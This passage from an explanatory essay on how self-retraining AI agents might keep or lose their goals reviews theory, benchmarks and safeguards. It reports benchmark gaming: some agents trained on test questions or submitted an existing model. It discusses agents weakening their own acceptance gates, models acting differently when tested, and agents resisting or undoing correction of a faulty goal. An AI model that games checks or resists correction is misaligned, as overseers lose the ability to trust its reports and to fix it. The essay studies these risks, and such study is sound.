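One of their examples is a chess agent that discovers a command for setting its utility to the maximum, whatever happens in the game. To put numbers on it, suppose the agent wins 60% of its games while it is trying to win and 10% once it no longer cares, and each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Keeping the goal is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The value of the rewrite depends on the kind of agent:

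| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Behaviour it predicts for itself | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Its current behaviour | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | Its behaviour after the rewrite | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because the new function gives every future game the top score. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee any effect on its play, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse, because it expects 0.6 from the current game and only 0.1 from each later one.

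Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal strategy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that every optimal strategy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. They warn that agents built to maximize utility moment by moment, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, have an incentive to change their goals.

The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal strategy and knows what each modification would do to it. No language model meets either condition. In most training loops, the training algorithm computes the update from the loss, and the model doesn't evaluate it. The self-trained agents that lost refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiments resemble the ignorant agent in this respect, because nothing in the loop took the lost refusals into account. The theorem explains why an agent that understood its own training might protect its goals,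 but it isn't evidence that current models do.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goal also has to judge whether its next version will pursue it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied this problem for agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the action serves its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true:

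$$\Box_T \varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$. To fully trust a successor that also uses $T$, it would need to prove that if $T$ proves a statement $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that if $T$ proves this principle for some statement, it also proves the statement itself. Let $\varphi$ be "this action serves the goal". An agent that could prove the principle for every action could then prove that every action serves its goal, including disastrous ones. If its reasoning is consistent, it can fully trust only successors that use a weaker system, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed partial ways around the obstacle, but these had drawbacks.

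Engineers train neural networks without proving anything about how the networks will act, so the obstacle doesn't apply directly. An agent retraining a neural network would have to rely on tests, which can give good evidence about a successor but always leave some chance of error.

### A goal that yields data and tests

Every protective method needs prompts, responses or weights that reflect the goal, and researchers have found these for refusal. Fang and colleagues' models even generated their own safety examples for replay, though most of the benefit depended on a separate classifier that identified the unsafe answers. The models could produce data about their own behaviour, but they needed an outside standard for which answers were right.

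There is much less evidence for a broad goal such as honesty. An agent would have to specify what honesty requires in many kinds of situations, and it might begin by consulting its own description of its values, which can be wrong.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested how closely an agent's behaviour follows its self-description. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and started with a description that stressed careful reasoning and awareness of uncertainty. Tallam replaced that description with one that stressed quick, decisive action, and had the agent interact repeatedly with users who preferred speed and confidence. The agent stored memories of these exchanges. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five risky questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

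| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

About two-thirds of the change in style remained after the original description was restored ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). An agent that wrote its training data from that description would have been trying to preserve a character it no longer had.

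The experiment used only five questions and one model as judge, and it changed no weights. It also had no condition in which the agent stored the same user preferences under its original description, so some of the remaining shift may be the agent doing what its users had asked for.

Output matching partly avoids the problem of self-description, because it copies the earlier model's behavior instead of its description of itself. But someone still has to choose the prompts used to compare the two models, which requires judging what the goal covers.

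### Weights and computing power

An agent can retrain itself only if the people who run it give it access to its own weights. A company that hosts a commercial model controls any changes to its weights, while anyone with enough hardware can train a model whose weights are public.

Agents have trained small models cheaply. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a target test, and ten hours on one H100 processor. The processor time costs up to about $30. The agent has to find data, write the training code and submit a finished model without human help.

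An agent's own model is usually much larger than the models used in the benchmarks. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* has 379 billion weights and takes up 758 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so holding it would require ten processors with 80 GB of memory each. Full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory for gradients and the optimizer's records, and output matching usually adds a frozen copy of the model. LoRA reduces both memory requirements, partly because its frozen base model can serve as the copy. A large developer can easily provide this much hardware, but the benchmark results come from much smaller models.

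### Skill at training

PostTrainBench combines four base models with seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), creative writing and medical advice. The overall score is a weighted average. These are some of the results from 2026:

| Agent or model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base models before training | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
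| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* (2026) |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer system | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Official instruction-tuned versions | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

Progress has been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the table, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

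Part of the early gain came from teaching the base models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues found that these models scored 18.1 without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Agents did best where the test gave a clear signal. Models trained by the TrainExplorer system averaged 92.0% on function calling, compared with 85.0% for the official versions, but only 34.7% on creative writing, compared with 70.2%. A goal such as honesty is more like creative writing, because no simple rule marks each answer right or wrong.

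The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent can teach a model a new skill without damaging its old dispositions, which is what goal preservation most needs. A high score shows that the agent can teach the skill, but the agent loses no points if the model gets worse at everything else. The agents also start from base models, which have few trained values to lose.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed that fine-tuning can improve an agent's ability to train other models. They built 281 training tasks from research papers and an existing collection of tests, recorded stronger models working on them, and kept only the sessions that avoided common mistakes and produced a better model. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same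 setup.

Even strong agents wasted many training runs. Only 21% of GPT-5.5's iterations and 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's improved on what came before. Agents often left the end-of-answer token misconfigured, so the finished model kept writing after its answer was complete. An agent that retrained itself could discard such failures if its tests detected them. The TrainExplorer system helps diagnose problems by changing only one part of the training procedure at a time. Without this rule, its score with one of the base models fell from 37.8 to 34.2. The same practice could help identify which change had weakened a goal.

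Gao and colleagues state that they did not use their trained models to train improved versions of those models, and they leave this to future work. Absolute Zero and the other self-training methods described earlier update the agent's own model, but people designed those training loops, and in none of them did an agent try to preserve a goal.

### Keeping an anchor

Preserving an anchor is the easiest requirement to meet, at least in terms of storage. The weights can be copied exactly, and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) can reveal whether anyone has altered the copy. As with any series of training rounds, the agent would also have to decide whether to keep the original anchor or update it.

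Anchors become less useful when the successor has a different design. EWC compares each weight with its earlier value, which doesn't work if the new network has more layers or arranges them differently. Output matching still works across designs, as long as both models divide text into the same tokens. If they don't, their probabilities can't be compared one to one, and the simplest remaining option is to train the successor on text the old model wrote. Each of these methods preserves less detail than the one before. An agent could use any of them if it only adjusted its weights, but would have to rely on examples of its behaviour if it redesigned itself.

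### A check the agent can trust

An agent with a perfect anchor could still accept a bad successor if its test was unreliable. In PostTrainBench, agents had access to a test they were trying to do well on. Rank and colleagues found that some trained on the test questions, and others submitted an existing instruction-tuned model instead of training their own. A separate language model reviewed the runs, and those it flagged received only the base model's score. An agent that retrained itself would also test whether its goals had survived, so that test would need similar protection from the training process.

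Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a rule for accepting changes, called Two-Gate. One gate requires a clear improvement on validation data, which the agent doesn't train on:

$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \leq \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the error rate on the validation data, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the models before and after the change. The margin $\varepsilon_V$ allows for the gap between measured and true error, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The other gate limits how complex the model may become.

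If the data come from an unchanging source and the other assumptions hold, every accepted change very probably lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. This also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If it starts with 20% error, can reach 5% at best, and uses a $\tau$ of one percentage point, it can accept at most 15 changes.

The guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the gate. A second gate could protect the first, but the second would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring any change to the gate to preserve the same limit on complexity.

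Two-Gate also measures prediction error, not whether the agent has kept its goal. To protect a goal with this method, the agent would need validation data that reflected that goal, which again raises the problem of how to state it. A measured improvement would also be weaker evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognized a test.

### Self-changes that undermine learning

Two-Gate limits complexity because a change that looks useful can leave an agent less able to learn. Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way.

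Suppose an agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ has $d + 1$ adjustable coefficients and can fit any labels on $d + 1$ points. With 20 training examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit them perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new numbers correctly. An agent that raised the degree whenever this improved the fit could approve each increase and still end up with a polynomial that fits the training examples perfectly but may misclassify new numbers.

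Wang and colleagues prove that learning from a limited sample remains reliable for every possible source of data if and only if the combined set of models the agent could reach has a bounded VC dimension. Their proof that an agent would exceed this bound requires a stronger assumption, that the agent's utility function directly rewards greater complexity.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to safety. Human feedback, written constitutions and tests for dangerous behaviour either give the agent something to learn from or control it. If the agent changes itself in ways that leave it unable to generalize from a limited number of corrections, later corrections may have little effect. Replaying examples of the agent's goals could fail for the same reason, since the agent might memorize the examples without applying them in other situations.

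The mathematics is too pessimistic to predict when this would happen in a large network. The margin in the Two-Gate rule is roughly

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on the VC dimension, $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta_V$ is the accepted chance of failure. If $K$ were 7 billion, about the number of weights in a small language model, a margin of 0.1 would take some 700 billion validation examples. Real networks generalize well from far less data, so exceeding the limit doesn't mean that learning will fail in practice. The loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues observed is more direct evidence that repeated training can impair learning, although they didn't study agents that chose their own changes.

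### Familiar cases and new ones

Protective methods preserve a model's responses to particular prompts, but a goal should also guide its behaviour in situations nobody listed. Suppose a model declines requests that would harm people, and all the harmful requests in its replay buffer are also illegal. A model that declined only illegal requests would give the same answers to every stored prompt. Retraining could therefore replace the first rule with the second without raising the replay loss, and the model would then help with requests that are legal but harmful.

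Replaying stored prompts can protect more than the behaviour those prompts exercise. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the protection extended to other values, but Shi and colleagues found it weaker for behaviour that the replayed text didn't exercise.

An agent that retrains itself could keep a frozen copy of its original model and add the copy's responses to new prompts to its training data. This could help keep its goals stable in situations that its earlier training data didn't cover. But the copy has no information from after it was saved, so its answers about newer technologies or kinds of work may be poor even by the standards of its original goal.

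### Tasks that reward the opposite behaviour

Most experiments on forgetting use new tasks that are unrelated to the old behaviour. Learning school maths, for example, doesn't require a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so some setting of the weights can allow both. But if the new task rewards behaviour that the agent's goal forbids, no setting can satisfy both the task and the goal.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that agents that learn on the job will often meet tasks with harmful incentives. A developer can remove these incentives from its training data, but a job may still reward harmful behaviour. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation when they work in sales. It adds that researchers still have a poor understanding of how training on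 one task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere.

The formula given earlier for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows how much the incentive matters. Suppose a model misleads customers 1% of the time before training, and misleading them earns one extra point of reward. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.5, the odds of misleading rise by a factor of $e^2$, and the optimal model under this objective misleads 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$ and the rate is 99.6%. A penalty too weak to offset this incentive might still be adequate for an unrelated task.

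A stronger penalty would help but would also make the agent slower to learn legitimate skills. One suggestion in the forum post is regular character training, which teaches a model stable traits, perhaps in small amounts every day before the model returns to work. The post expresses cautious optimism that such methods will improve. An agent could also leave out of its training any rewards that conflict with its goals, if it recognized the conflict in time.

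### Goals revised through reflection

An agent may also change its goals by thinking about them. The forum post describes what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, concerned above all with maximizing welfare. That person may come to care more about animals, but in extreme forms the same reasoning could justify atrocities.

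Several things could prompt an agent to reflect in this way. Its goals may conflict, as when being helpful requires being less than fully honest, and it may respond by ranking one above the other. It may face situations in which human preferences are unclear. A change in its beliefs about the world can also lead it to question its values. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing beyond psychological continuity, then argued that people shouldn't care greatly about their own future while ignoring the welfare of others. Developers may also encourage reflection. *Claude's Constitution* expresses the hope that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

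Reflection matters more for an agent that learns continually because a conclusion that would otherwise disappear at the end of a conversation can enter the agent's memory or its next training run. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about how likely agents are to reflect on their highest-level goals, and it offers arguments rather than experiments.

By contrast, Everitt and colleagues' theory predicts that if learning about values changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will prefer to become one that no longer learns. Which prediction fits depends partly on the agent's original goal. An agent whose goal is to follow a fixed rule has a reason to resist revision, while one whose goal is to do what people would want on reflection has a reason to keep learning. A penalty on changed outputs can't distinguish a better understanding of the old goal from a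 new goal, because both change the agent's answers.

The post's main proposal is to keep reasoning and memory in readable text, so that people can notice a worrying change and intervene. This would work less well for changes that training had already made to the weights.

### Repair that outpaces damage

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a more optimistic account in *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), which distinguishes three ways of having a goal. An agent stores a goal if a sentence somewhere states it. The goal is stable if the agent's deliberate changes to itself don't lead the agent away from the goal. The agent possesses the goal if the rest of its mind would rebuild the goal after the sentence was deleted. A person's honesty is similar, since it is also part of their habits, memories and relationships.

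Goertzel argues that many small changes need not add up to a large one if the agent repairs itself between them. A simple formula illustrates this. Let $d_n$ be the agent's distance from its goal after $n$ changes. If repair removes a share $\rho$ of the existing distance before each change, and the change then adds at most $b$,

$$d_{n+1} \leq (1 - \rho)\, d_n + b$$

and an agent that starts at its goal never gets farther away than $b/\rho$. With $b = 0.1$ and repair of 20%, the limit is 0.5, however many changes follow. Without repair, the distance could reach 5 after 50 changes and 50 after 500. The result depends on repair keeping up with the damage. If repair could never remove more than 0.05 at a time, the distance could grow by 0.05 with every change and would have no limit.

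The theory also explains why an agent would need both a gate and repair. A gate that checks deliberate changes doesn't stop gradual damage from forgetting or corrupted files. Repair alone can fail if the agent approves a single change so large that too little remains to rebuild from. Goertzel therefore proposes a gate that allows larger changes when the goal is in good condition and refuses them while the agent is recovering.

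Goertzel suggests measuring how well an agent possesses a goal by damaging a copy of the agent in controlled ways and timing its recovery. He had not run these experiments when he wrote the essay, so the claim that his OmegaClaw agents can possess goals remains untested. Those agents store knowledge in a graph, where explicit rules could reconnect a value to the memories that support it, whereas a neural network has no such rules for its weights.

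Goertzel says that a language model's goals are usually in its prompt, and that deleting them has no further consequences. This overlooks trained dispositions, since a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests even when its prompt doesn't tell it to. Some trained behaviour also recovers quickly after damage. In two of the experiments described earlier, ten examples were enough to restore refusals, but researchers supplied them. An agent would have the disposition in Goertzel's sense only if it noticed the damage and produced the examples itself.

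### Copies that retrain separately

If many copies of an agent retrain on different work, their goals could diverge even if each copy drifts only slightly. In the earlier example of random steps of length 0.1, a model was typically about 1 away from the original after 100 rounds. Two copies drifting independently would typically be about 1.4 apart by then. If both had to stay within 0.1 of the same original, they could never be more than 0.2 apart.

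Competition between copies of an agent could also weaken protection, though this is an inference from the methods' drawbacks, not an experimental result. Suppose that 99% of copies protect their goals and 1% don't, and that operators give more work to copies that perform better. If the unprotected copies multiply 5% faster in each round because they learn slightly more, they will make up half of the total after about 94 rounds and 94% after 150. This could happen without any copy deciding to abandon its goal. With an advantage of 1%, the unprotected copies would need about 460 rounds to reach half.

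The size of the effect depends on how much protection lowers performance, which varies widely. In Alssum and colleagues' comparison, EWC cut the programming score by more than half, while A-GEM left it unchanged. The effect also depends on what operators select for. If they test every copy for the goal and retire those that fail, unprotected copies lose their advantage.

Sharing memories or weight updates would keep copies more alike, but it could also spread a changed goal from one copy to the rest. The forum post cites researcher Alex Mallen's argument that values concerned with gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a motive to shape the others.

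### Preserving a faulty goal

These methods work the same way whether or not the protected goal is a good one. A replay buffer, penalty or frozen copy that helps a developer keep a model's safety training could also help an agent keep a goal that its developers specified badly, just as output matching preserved Mistral's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent will resist correction if its first utility function is wrong, for the same reason that it refuses to damage itself. A reader's comment on Goertzel's essay raises a similar objection to self-repair. The distance measure treats damage and justified correction alike, as moves away from the present goal, so an agent that deeply held a faulty goal might undo the correction and restore the fault.

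Developers who control the anchor can replace the faulty examples and retrain the model to match the corrected ones. If only the agent can change the anchor, any correction depends on the judgement of the agent that needs correcting.
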